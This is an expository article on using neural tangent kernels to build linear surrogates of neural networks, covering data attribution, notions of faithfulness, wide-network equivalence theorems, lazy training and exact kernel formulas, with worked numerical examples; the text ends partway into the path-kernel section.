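# Linear surrogates of neural networks built from neural tangent kernels, and how faithfully they explain the network

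## How a linear model over kernel similarities can stand in for a network

A neural network that classifies pictures is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training program sets them by running labelled pictures through the formula, measuring the error, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, many thousands of times. Nobody can tell from the trained parameters what any single picture contributed. If the network labels a picture of an antelope "deer", its owner may want to know which training pictures led to the mistake.

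A surrogate model is a simpler model that stands in for the network and explains what it does. One well-studied family of surrogates consists of linear classifiers whose inputs are similarities between the new picture and each training picture. Each training picture then raises or lowers the score of a class, and these contributions can be listed. The approach has a theoretical basis when the similarity is a neural tangent kernel (NTK), which compares how two pictures would change the network's parameters. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the NTK to describe how networks train, and researchers later adopted it for explanation. Strictly, the list of contributions explains the surrogate. It explains the network only as far as the two agree, and agreement can be defined in quite different ways.

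For an input x, a network with C classes computes C numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With two classes, a single logit f(x) is enough, and the probability of its class is 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), so a logit of 0 means an even chance. The gradient of the logit, ∇f(x), lists the rate at which the logit changes as each parameter alone increases. One can compute this gradient for an input whose class is unknown, because it doesn't depend on the correct label, unlike the gradient of the error used in training.

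### Kernels, the last layer and tangent features

A feature map φ turns an input into a vector of numbers, its features. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs. It equals the inner product of their feature vectors, k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 1 when an input is compared with itself.

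A trained network already contains feature maps. The obvious one maps an input to the activations of the last hidden layer, which the network computes just before its logits. The inner product of two inputs' activations is the conjugate kernel (CK). *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) defines it for networks of finite size. Each logit is a weighted sum of these activations, so the network is already a linear model in them, and all its nonlinearity is in the layers that produce them.

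Tangent features draw on the whole network. The feature list of an input is the gradient of the logit, φ(x) = ∇f(x), with as many entries as the network has parameters: about eleven million for ResNet18, a common image classifier of moderate size. The inner product of two such lists is the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The empirical NTK, or eNTK, is the kernel of an actual finite network at given parameter values, as opposed to the idealised kernel of an infinitely wide one. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler pointed out when they introduced the NTK that a finite network's kernel depends on the parameters and changes with them. It is therefore necessary to state when the kernel is computed. The eNTK before training is the initial kernel, and the eNTK after training is the after-kernel.

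Suppose the parameters move by a small step η along ∇f(x′), the direction that raises the logit of x′ fastest. The logit of x then changes by about η·K(x, x′). A high value therefore means that a parameter change that raises one input's logit also strongly raises the other's. If the value is zero, the other logit stays nearly unchanged, and if it is negative, the other logit falls.

For example, let f(x) = v·max(0, w·x) be a network with two parameters, v = 2 and w = 3. Where w·x is positive, the gradient has the entries w·x (for v) and v·x (for w). The input 1 therefore has tangent features (3, 2), the input 2 has (6, 4), and their eNTK is 3·6 + 2·4 = 26. A step of size 0.01 along (6, 4) changes v to 2.06 and w to 3.04. The kernel predicts that this step will raise the logit of the input 1 by 0.01·26 = 0.26, and the actual rise is 0.2624, from 6 to 6.2624. For the input −1, the max returns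 zero and both tangent features are zero, so a small step made for the input 2 does not change its logit.

In the same toy network, the last hidden layer has one activation, max(0, w·x), which is 3 for the first input and 6 for the second, so the conjugate kernel is 3 × 6 = 18. This is the first of the two terms that add up to the tangent kernel of 26, and the remaining 8 comes from the parameter in the earlier layer. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that, before any rescaling, the conjugate kernel is an additive part of the tangent kernel in any network that ends in a fully connected layer. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the conjugate kernel corresponds to training only the last layer, while the tangent kernel corresponds to training the entire model. Engel and colleagues suspect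 that the last layer has already discarded information that would help trace a decision to particular examples but doesn't help pick the class. They leave this as a conjecture that needs more work.

With more than two classes, each input has one gradient per class, and the full eNTK compares every class gradient of one input with every class gradient of the other. Most practical surrogates therefore use an approximation that takes less computation, such as the trace NTK, which keeps a single number per pair of inputs.

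There is a reason to expect tangent features to be good inputs for a surrogate. Near its final parameters θ*, a network is close to its first-order Taylor expansion,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + ∇f(x; θ*) · (θ − θ*).

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, a method for tracing predictions back to training data, describe the linear approximation around θ* as a change of perspective in which the network becomes a linear model that takes gradients as inputs instead of images. The approximation stays good over a whole training run only under lazy training, when the tangent features barely change.

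### The surrogate and its attributions

Engel and colleagues build their surrogate as a kernel generalized linear model, or kGLM:

kGLM(x) = W k(x, X) + b.

Here X is the set of N training examples, and k(x, X) is the list of similarities between x and each of them. The matrix W has one row per class and one column per training example, and b holds one constant per class. Softmax turns the result into probabilities, just as in the network. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has ten classes and 50,000 training examples, so W has 500,000 entries.

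Engel and colleagues fit W and b to the true labels of the training set, the same labels the network learned from, rather than to the network's outputs. Anything the surrogate shares with this network in particular, and not with any other competent classifier of the same pictures, must therefore come from the kernel.

A weighted sum of similarities is the same thing as a linear model in the features. For one class with weights wᵢ,

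Σ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ) = Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) · φ(x) = u · φ(x), where u = Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ).

On the right stands an ordinary linear model with one coefficient per feature, which for tangent features means one per parameter of the network. On the left stands the same model with one coefficient per training example. The version on the left is the one that makes an explanation possible, since it is already a sum over training examples. Data attribution, in the sense of Park and colleagues, is any method that gives each training example a score for its importance to an output. Engel and colleagues take the score straight from the sum. For a given class,

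A(x, xᵢ) = Wᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b/N.

Adding the contributions of all N training examples gives Σ Wᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + N·(b/N) = W k(x, X) + b, which is exactly the surrogate's logit for that class. The b/N term is included only to make the sum equal the logit. It is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Suppose a surrogate has two training pictures, a deer and an antelope, and a single logit for "deer". A new photograph has similarity 0.9 to the deer and 0.2 to the antelope. The deer's weight is 2, the antelope's is −1, and there is no bias. The deer contributes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the antelope −1 × 0.2 = −0.2, so the logit is 1.6 and the probability of "deer" is 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or 0.83. With a bias of 0.4, the logit would be 2.0. Splitting that bias equally between the pictures would add 0.2 to each attribution, bringing the antelope's to zero. With 50,000 pictures,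 the same bias would add 0.000008 to each.

A large attribution requires a large weight as well as a large similarity, so the most similar training picture may have a small one. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) worked this out earlier for the last layer in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. They call training points with positive contributions excitatory and those with negative contributions inhibitory. In one of their examples, a network had labelled an antelope as a deer. Many of the most inhibitory training pictures showed an antelope with another animal and carried the other animal's label. Training on these pictures had in effect taught the network not to answer "antelope" when a small antelope stood next to something big.

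Yeh and colleagues prove that the decomposition is exact for the last layer if training adds a penalty λ‖Θ‖² on the last-layer weights Θ and stops at a point where the gradient with respect to Θ is zero. Solving for Θ at that point gives Θ = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, where φ(xᵢ) are the last-layer activations and αᵢ is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its logits, times −1/(2λn), with n the number of training examples. The logits of a new input x are then Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ) · φ(x), a weighted sum of conjugate-kernel similarities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, αᵢ is proportional to the true label minus the predicted probability, so examples that the network fits with confidence get small weights and badly fitted ones get large weights. If a network was trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues first refit its last layer to reproduce the old outputs. The derivation relies on the logits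 being linear in the last-layer weights. They are not linear in all the parameters together, so the same steps do not generally give an exact sum for tangent features, and the match between surrogate and network has to be proved under special conditions or measured.

### What "faithful" can mean

Engel and colleagues call a surrogate faithful when its outputs track those of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, require more of a faithful explanation. It must accurately represent the reasoning process behind a prediction, which they distinguish from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation looks to people. Park and colleagues judge an attribution by whether it correctly predicts what the model would do after training on different data. Evidence that a method meets one of these criteria may be no evidence that it meets the others.

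A surrogate has output fidelity if it agrees with the network on the same inputs. Ideally, their softmax probabilities would be equal for every possible input x. Engel and colleagues instead measure agreement on a test set with a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Any such figure describes agreement only on the inputs tested. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gives examples from small language models trained on balanced parentheses and on code completion. Simplified versions of these models, made by clustering or by reducing the dimension of the hidden states, matched the originals well on data like the training data but less well on tests of systematic generalization.

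Output fidelity also differs from accuracy on the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, but its R² on the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear regression fitted directly to the data. Accuracy and fidelity therefore need to be measured separately. Lower accuracy is not in itself a defect in a surrogate used to understand the network, because a good surrogate should copy the network's errors too.

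A surrogate has counterfactual fidelity if it correctly predicts what happens when someone removes some training examples and retrains the network. An example's share of the present logit is a different quantity from the effect of removing that example, even if the two are often correlated. In the worked example, the antelope's share is −0.2, so deleting its term from the sum raises the logit to 1.8 and the probability from 0.83 to 0.86. But refitting the surrogate without the antelope would also change the weight on the deer, and retraining the network would change its parameters, and therefore its tangent features and the similarities. Comparing the images is not a reliable way to judge the effect of a removal either, because, as Park and colleagues warn, two images may look alike without one having much effect on how the model treats the other. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets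 Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis of Park and colleagues' method, the approximations in TRAK can rank the training points quite differently from their true influence and still separate the highly influential ones from the rest.

The most demanding claim is that the surrogate arrives at its outputs in the same way as the network, and equal outputs cannot establish this. If the worked example had a different kernel, with similarities 0.8 and 0.4, and weights 1.5 and 1, the logit would still be 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, but the antelope would now count in favour of "deer". Two surrogates can therefore match a network's output exactly on an input and differ in which training pictures support the answer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the point with COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk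 of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that a kGLM "reasons" like its network, and they treat the resemblance as an assumption to check for each pair.

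*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agreement in outputs carries over to agreement in reasons, though its surrogates are language models standing in for one another. The study compared eleven models on yes/no questions about a passage, then deleted sentences from the prompt one at a time and compared how far each deletion moved the answer. For the typical pair of models, the answers shared 72% of their variance and the effects of deletion shared 45%. The second figure was lower for every pair. Part of the gap arises because capable models agree by being right. It narrows when the comparison includes only questions with the same correct answer, and can even reverse when both models answer correctly. The percentages do not transfer to kernel surrogates, because these attributions concern the text of the prompt, not training data. But a kGLM fitted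 to the true labels is especially prone to the same problem, since it can match the network's outputs by being right without sharing the network's reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information by definition, so a search for counterexamples will always find some. They prefer to identify the models, tasks and regions of the input space for which an explanation is faithful enough to use.

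### Linear in the features

These surrogates are harder to read than the word "linear" suggests. A model that is linear in the raw input has a weight for each pixel or word, so a reader can see what pushes the answer up or down, but such a model often cannot imitate a network at all. Eshbaugh trained a small network on the curve x·sin(x) between −4 and 4, which it learned almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. The best straight-line surrogate for that network had an R² of about −0.01, no better than a constant. A kernel surrogate avoids this limit because it is linear only in its tangent features, which are as nonlinear in the input as the network is.

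The drawback is that the features mean nothing to a reader. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes two things people want from a transparent model: a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and each input and weight has an intuitive meaning. Linear models lose the first when they have very many inputs and the second when the inputs are heavily engineered. A tangent-kernel surrogate has both problems. Its prediction for one CIFAR-10 picture is a sum of 50,000 terms per class, and the similarity in each term is an inner product over millions of derivatives. A user can still look at the training pictures and see how much a certain deer picture counted toward "deer", but not whether its antlers or the grass in the background made the difference.

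It is also unsafe to keep only the largest terms of the sum, as explanations by example usually do when they show a handful of training pictures. Engel and colleagues never found a small number of pictures dominating the attributions of their image classifiers. The top few accounted for little of the total attribution, and they conclude that showing those pictures without the whole distribution can mislead. They attribute this spread to the cosine scaling of their kernel, since unscaled kernels gave a different spread. Park and colleagues instead set small scores to zero, because earlier retraining experiments had found that a network's output on a test example tends to depend on only a few training examples. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish a picture's share of a logit from the effect of removing that picture from the training set, since a decision can be a sum of thousands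 of small shares and still be sensitive to the loss of only a few pictures.

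## Theorems for very wide networks, and where their conditions fail

Theorems show that if a network's layers are wide enough and its training meets some further conditions, the trained network computes nearly the same function as its tangent-kernel surrogate, a regression on the NTK similarities between an input and the training examples.

### From gradient descent to kernel regression

Suppose training minimises the squared loss, ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the target for training example xᵢ. Suppose also that the steps are so small that the parameters move smoothly in time. They then move against the gradient of the loss at a speed set by the learning rate η:

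dθ/dt = −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

By the chain rule, the output for any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt, which gives

df(x)/dt = −η Σ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Here Kₜ is the eNTK at time t. Each training example moves the output for x in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to x. The equation holds for a network of any width, and integrating it over training leads to the path kernel. The equation is hard to solve because Kₜ changes as the parameters move.

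The linearized network avoids this difficulty. It is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network, taken here around the initial parameters θ₀ instead of the final ones, so its tangent features are ∇f(x; θ₀) whatever value θ takes. Its kernel therefore stays at the initial kernel K₀, and the equation has an explicit solution, which Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, write out. Let K be the table of initial kernel values between all pairs of training examples, y the list of targets, and f₀ the output before training. Then

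fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + K₀(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) (y − f₀(X)).

After long training the exponential vanishes, provided K has an inverse, and the result splits into two terms:

f(x) = K₀(x, X) K⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − K₀(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X)].

The first term is kernel regression, a weighted sum of similarities that reproduces every training target exactly. It has the same form as the surrogate of Engel and colleagues, but the theory gives its weights, K⁻¹y, so they don't need to be fitted. The bracketed term is what remains of the random function the network computed before training. It is zero on the training inputs and generally nonzero elsewhere.

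Suppose the only training example has target 1, initial output 0.2 and a kernel value of 4 with itself. A new input has initial output 0.5 and a kernel value of 2 with the example. Kernel regression predicts 2/4 × 1 = 0.5. The leftover is 0.5 − 2/4 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the trained linearized network outputs 0.9. Attributing all of the 0.9 to the training example would overstate its contribution by 0.4. The constant b of a kGLM can't correct this error across inputs, because the leftover varies between them.

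Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, describe the result as a kernel method with an offset, which they remove in their experiments. This can be done by training f − f₀ instead of f, or by giving every hidden unit a copy with the opposite output weight, so that the initial outputs cancel. The offset also affects accuracy. According to a result reviewed by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, the squared error of a very wide, fully connected network with random normal starting weights falls only as N^(−3/(d+3)), for N training examples in d dimensions, however smooth the target function is. In 15 dimensions the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

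Training also has to run long enough for the network to match kernel regression. The errors on the training set split into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt) at a learning rate of 1. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits: 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first component falls to 1% of its size after about 100 units of time, but the second takes about 4,300, and hundreds of others are slower still. If training stops earlier, the network matches the formula for fₜ(x) at that time, not the final kernel regression.

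### Why the kernel of a wide network stays still

All of this describes the linearized network. To carry it over to the real network, one has to show that the real eNTK hardly moves during training. A network with one hidden layer of n units shows why. Take a single number x as input and write

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vⱼ φ(uⱼx),

where φ is a smooth nonlinearity and every vⱼ and uⱼ starts as an independent random number of typical size 1. The factor 1/√n is the NTK scaling of the weights. The derivative with respect to vⱼ is φ(uⱼx)/√n, and the derivative with respect to uⱼ is vⱼφ′(uⱼx)x/√n. The eNTK is therefore

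K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ [φ(uⱼx)φ(uⱼx′) + vⱼ²φ′(uⱼx)φ′(uⱼx′)xx′].

This is an average over n independent random terms. By the law of large numbers, it approaches the same value for every random start as n grows. Jacot and colleagues proved this for networks of any depth.

In one training step with learning rate 1, every weight moves by about 1/√n, because every derivative is of order 1/√n. With 10,000 hidden units, that is about 0.01. The output still changes by about 1, because about 10,000 weights each contribute a shift of 0.01 times a derivative of 0.01. The kernel, however, is an average whose terms each change by only about 0.01, so it changes by at most about 0.01 too. As n grows, the change in the kernel goes to zero while the change in the output does not.

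Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant over any finite training time when the layers become infinitely wide one after another. In their experiments, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps in a network with 500 units per layer and stayed almost fixed in one with 10,000. Lee and colleagues let all layers widen together. They proved that the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearization throughout training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows, and so does the change in the kernel. Their proof requires the smallest eigenvalue λmin of the limiting kernel matrix to be positive and the learning rate to stay below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmax is the largest eigenvalue.

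In their measurements the kernel changed even less, by closer to 1/n. The eNTK at any one random initialization differs from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/√n, which is more than training changes it. Lee and colleagues accordingly found that the network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. This is a reason to compute the kernel from the network itself when the surrogate is meant to explain that particular network.

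Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved the equivalence for a network of finite width trained until it converges. For a fully connected network with the ReLU nonlinearity, max(0, z), and a test input of length 1, the outputs of the network and kernel regression differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights. The width must exceed a polynomial in the number of training examples, the depth and 1/λ₀, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Two nearly identical training inputs make λ₀ tiny, which increases the required width. The theorem doesn't specify the polynomial, so a practitioner can't use it to determine whether 10,000 units are enough. It also assumes that the network's output is multiplied by a small factor to suppress the initial output, and a smaller factor requires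 a greater width.

That guarantee covers one test input at a time, or a finite list of them. Li and colleagues cite a stronger guarantee for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and suitable initialization. With enough width, the gap stays below any chosen ε for all inputs in a bounded region and at all training times. This is ideal output fidelity, but only for networks that meet the conditions.

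### Lazy training at any width

Making a network wide keeps its tangent features nearly fixed, but Chizat and colleagues use a simpler method. They multiply the model's output by a large number α. If the initial output is zero, the parameters then need to move only a distance of order 1/α to fit the targets, so the tangent features barely change. The argument applies to nearly any model with smooth derivatives, including models that are not neural networks.

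For example, suppose a model with one parameter w outputs α(w² − 1), starts at w = 1, and is trained toward a target of 1. When α = 1, w must rise to √2 ≈ 1.41, and the derivative 2αw grows by 41%. When α = 100, w only has to rise to about 1.005, and the derivative grows by 0.5%.

Chizat and colleagues also give a criterion for when to expect lazy training under squared loss. The quantity

‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

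should be much smaller than 1, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, taken at the start. It compares how fast the derivatives change with how fast the error falls. With zero initial output, multiplying the model by α divides the quantity by α. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still train lazily.

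They then tested whether good image classifiers are lazy. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with α rising from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy fell substantially and then levelled off, as expected if the network had come to behave like its linearization. In a second experiment with widened networks, VGG-11 classified 89.7% of test images correctly in its ordinary form and 61.7% in its lazy form. A ResNet classified 91.0% correctly in its ordinary form and 56.7% in its lazy form.

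Part of this gap comes from unfinished training. The lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to gradient descent solving the linearized problem very slowly. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the infinite-width kernel of convolutional networks exactly and solving the regression directly. Their best kernel, from an 11-layer design that averages over all image positions before the last layer, reached 77.4% on CIFAR-10, against 82.9% for a network of the same design with 1,024 channels per layer. Without this averaging and with 21 layers, the network scored 75.6% and the kernel 64.1%, a gap that shows the two often give different answers. With only three layers, the kernel did better than the network, 64.5% to 60.0%.

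Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network on all of CIFAR-10 alongside its linearization, and the outputs of the two stayed close. Their network had 1,024 channels in every layer and used NTK scaling, squared loss and steps small enough to approximate smooth motion. Despite the apparent conflict, this result is compatible with that of Chizat and colleagues, who claim only that the wide networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit. A network can be set up to follow its linearization closely, but the setups that give the best accuracy are different.

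### Wide networks that learn features

Even infinite width doesn't guarantee lazy training. In the network with one hidden layer, the mean-field scaling divides the output by n instead of √n and multiplies the learning rate by n to compensate. The derivative with respect to uⱼ is then of order 1/n, but the larger learning rate moves uⱼ by an amount of order 1. Each hidden unit therefore responds differently to its inputs after a single step, however wide the layer is. The kernel, rescaled to account for the new learning rate, is still an average over units, but every term in it changes by an amount of order 1, and so does the average.

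Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, work through this comparison and generalise it. They consider all scalings in which the layer multipliers, the size of the initial weights and the learning rate are powers of the width. Some make training blow up as the width grows, and others leave the function unchanged. Every remaining scaling leads to exactly one of two limits. In a kernel limit, the outputs follow a discrete-step version of the equation for df(x)/dt with a fixed kernel. In a feature-learning limit, the activations of the last hidden layer change by an amount that does not vanish. The proof assumes a fully connected network with a tanh or smoothed ReLU nonlinearity, and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width.

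Yang and Hu show that under the default scaling in common software, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep training stable, which leads to a kernel limit. Networks of ordinary width with the same scaling do learn features, so the limit describes them poorly. Yang and Hu also propose a scaling, μP, in which every layer changes as much as possible without diverging.

Yang and Hu trained networks in both limits on Word2Vec, a task in which a network learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the NTK limit, but cities separated from states in the feature-learning limit. The NTK limit didn't separate them because activations in a kernel limit keep the similarities they had before training. A conjugate kernel computed from such a network would therefore contain no information about what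 the network learned.

### The conditions and ordinary practice

The proofs of equivalence require the width to be large relative to the training set, and ordinary networks aren't that wide. Lee and colleagues observed that the gap between a network and its linearization shrinks with width but grows with the number of training examples. ResNet18's widest layers have 512 channels, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Large language models train on trillions of tokens (pieces of words), and their layer widths are many orders of magnitude smaller than that number.

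The theorems require small training steps, but practitioners usually make steps as large as possible to speed up training, as Yang and Hu note. NTK scaling also matters because it affects step size. Ordinary software leaves out the factor 1/√n and draws smaller initial weights instead, so the network can compute the same functions but responds differently to a given learning rate. Lee and colleagues show that both versions train identically if one adjusts each layer's learning rate to the width. A learning rate tuned for speed or accuracy at one width generally does not follow that rule.

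The regression formula also requires squared loss, whereas most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. This violation is milder, because Lee and colleagues derive the linear approximation for cross-entropy too. But cross-entropy gives the logits no finite target, so some of them keep growing. If the network and its linearization already differ when this growth begins, the gap between them becomes much larger late in training.

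A surrogate can still be accurate when a theorem's conditions fail, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network with momentum and batches of eight images, a setup their theorem does not cover, and the network still followed its linearization.

### A numerical test of the equivalence

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested the theorem of Arora and colleagues on simulated data. In each of 50 trials, they generated 1,000 inputs with 15 coordinates each and drew the responses from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any two inputs have a covariance given by a kernel. The kernel was the infinite-width NTK of a network with one hidden layer and bias terms. They used two thirds of the points for training and the rest for testing.

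The networks had one or two hidden layers of 10,000 units. They were trained by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002, for 3,000 passes through the data with one hidden layer and 6,000 with two. They were compared with regressions using other kernels: the NTK that had generated the data and its two-layer version, the original NTK formula of Jacot and colleagues, the formula of Arora and colleagues without bias terms, the Gaussian process kernel of a network with random weights, and a Laplacian kernel, which is not derived from a network. The table gives the root mean squared error on the test points, averaged over the trials.

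| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK with biases (one-layer version generated the data) | 0.0629 | 0.0629 |
| NTK, original formula | 0.0630 | 0.0629 |
| NTK without biases | 0.0809 | 0.0836 |
| Gaussian process kernel | 0.0634 | 0.0635 |
| Laplacian kernel (no layers) | 0.104 | – |

The networks' errors were about three times those of the matching kernels, a gap too large to be due to chance given standard errors of at most 0.0022. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice. They also observed that a second layer cut the network's error by about 7% but hardly changed the kernels' errors. The Gaussian process kernel did as well as the NTK, although, in their view, it describes an untrained network.

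The networks did not compute the kernel regression. Because the responses came from a known Gaussian process, regression with its kernel has the lowest expected squared error of any method. Any other method's expected squared error is this minimum plus its mean squared distance from the kernel's predictions. For the network with one hidden layer, the root-mean-square distance is about √(0.207² − 0.063²), or 0.20. Departures from the kernel's predictions therefore always add expected error on these data, but on CIFAR-10 they often made the networks more accurate.

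The cause of the disagreement is much less clear. The theorem describes a network that has converged, but training here stopped after a fixed number of passes. Liu and colleagues do not report the training error, so it is unclear whether the networks had fitted their data. Random starting weights also add an offset to the predictions, which the kernel regressions omit and the small multiplier in the theorem suppresses. Either effect could cause the disagreement even if the theorem is true.

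The inputs may also violate the theorem's assumption that each has length 1. Liu and colleagues describe arranging them in a matrix with 15 rows and 1,000 columns and scaling each row to length 1. Taken literally, this gives the inputs an average squared length of 0.015. The kernel barely distinguishes such short inputs. By the published formula, a typical input has a similarity of about 3.017 with itself and 2.988 with another input. The responses within a trial then vary so little that guessing their average every time would give an error of about √0.029, or 0.17, which is lower than either network's error. If that reading is right, the networks had learned almost nothing about the differences between inputs. Slow training would be a natural explanation, because nearly identical inputs produce tiny eigenvalues, and errors shrink slowest along the corresponding eigenvectors.

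The two additional observations are weak evidence. The two-layer network trained for twice as many passes, so its lower error may come from longer training. Regression with the Gaussian process kernel does learn from data, because it corresponds to training only the last layer of a network, as Arora and colleagues explain. The theorem does not imply that such a network predicts worse than one with every layer trained.

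A fairer test would start from zero output, or include the offset, and compare the network with the formula for fₜ(x) at the moment training stops. Lee and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind using 256 CIFAR-10 images and a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, and the predicted outputs followed the real ones closely. Liu and colleagues' experiment does support the narrower point that a width of 10,000, a small learning rate and thousands of passes through the data are not enough to make a network equal to its kernel regression.

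### What linearized networks capture and miss

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, treat linearized networks as a solvable model, as physicists treat the hydrogen atom. In their account, the linearized model shows how a network's architecture favours some functions over others, and researchers can accurately predict the linearized network's average test error. The model also reproduces scaling laws and double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows.

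The main omission is feature learning. A linearized network has fixed features, so it often needs far more examples than a real network to learn the same task, and theories based on it overestimate how much data networks need. Linearization also makes training a linear problem, which avoids the difficulties of optimising a real network's non-convex loss. Simon and colleagues conclude that the NTK limit is probably not the right infinite-width limit to study, though they cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear.

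Feature learning makes the choice of kernel important for a surrogate. In the kernel limit, the initial kernel and the after-kernel are the same. Once the features change, the initial kernel describes the network only as it was before training. The after-kernel reflects what the network has learned, and Engel and colleagues use it for their surrogates, but the equivalence theorems don't cover regression on a kernel that has changed during training.

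## Exact kernel formulas for networks of ordinary size

The theorems for very wide networks give approximations that improve with width. Other results give formulas that hold at any width, either exactly or with an error that depends on the size of the training steps. Each formula expresses the output of a trained network as a sum over kernel similarities or tangent features. The formulas have different limitations: some require a complete record of training, some require a penalty on the weights, and one has a coefficient for each parameter instead of each training example.

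### A network with two parameters

A very small network is enough to test the formulas by hand:

f(x) = u₁³x₁ + u₂³x₂.

The network is linear in its input but not in its parameters u₁ and u₂, so the two coefficients u₁³ and u₂³ describe the trained network completely. Training starts at u = (1, 0.5), where the coefficients are 1 and 0.125. It minimises ½(f − 8)² in infinitely small steps on a single example, the input (1, 1) with target 8.

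The parameters change at the rates du₁/dt = 3ru₁² and du₂/dt = 3ru₂², where r = 8 − f is the remaining error, so 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ keeps its starting value of 1 throughout training. Training ends when u₁³ + u₂³ = 8. These two conditions give u = (1.975, 0.664), so the trained coefficients are 7.707 and 0.293.

The linearized network ends up with different coefficients. At the start, the training input has tangent features (3, 0.75), so its kernel value with itself is 9 + 0.5625 = 9.5625. The initial output is 1.125, which is 6.875 below the target of 8. The linearized network splits this 6.875 in the ratio 9 to 0.5625 and adds the shares to the initial coefficients, which gives 7.471 and 0.529. Kernel regression from zero with the after-kernel uses the final tangent features (11.706, 1.322) instead. Their squares are 137.02 and 1.75, and splitting the full target of 8 in that ratio gives coefficients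 of 7.899 and 0.101.

All three pairs add up to 8, so the three models agree on the training input. On the input (0, 1), the network outputs 0.293, the linearized network 0.529 and the after-kernel regression 0.101. Part of the after-kernel regression's error comes from ignoring the initial function. If it keeps the initial coefficients and distributes only the missing 6.875, it outputs 0.212 on (0, 1), which is closer to the network's output but still too low. The rest of the error comes from using one kernel for the whole of training. The second coefficient receives 5.9% of the learned change at the start of training and 1.3% at the end. Over the whole run it receives 2.4%, which neither the initial nor the final kernel reproduces.

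### The path kernel

The obvious remedy is to add up the kernel over the whole run, as Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proposed. The starting point is the equation for df(x)/dt that also underlies the wide-network theorems. For a general loss and a learning rate of 1 it reads

df(x)/dt = −Σ Lᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ),

where Lᵢ′(t) is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to the network's output on that example, and Kₜ is the eNTK at time t. Integrating over training gives

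f(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ Lᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

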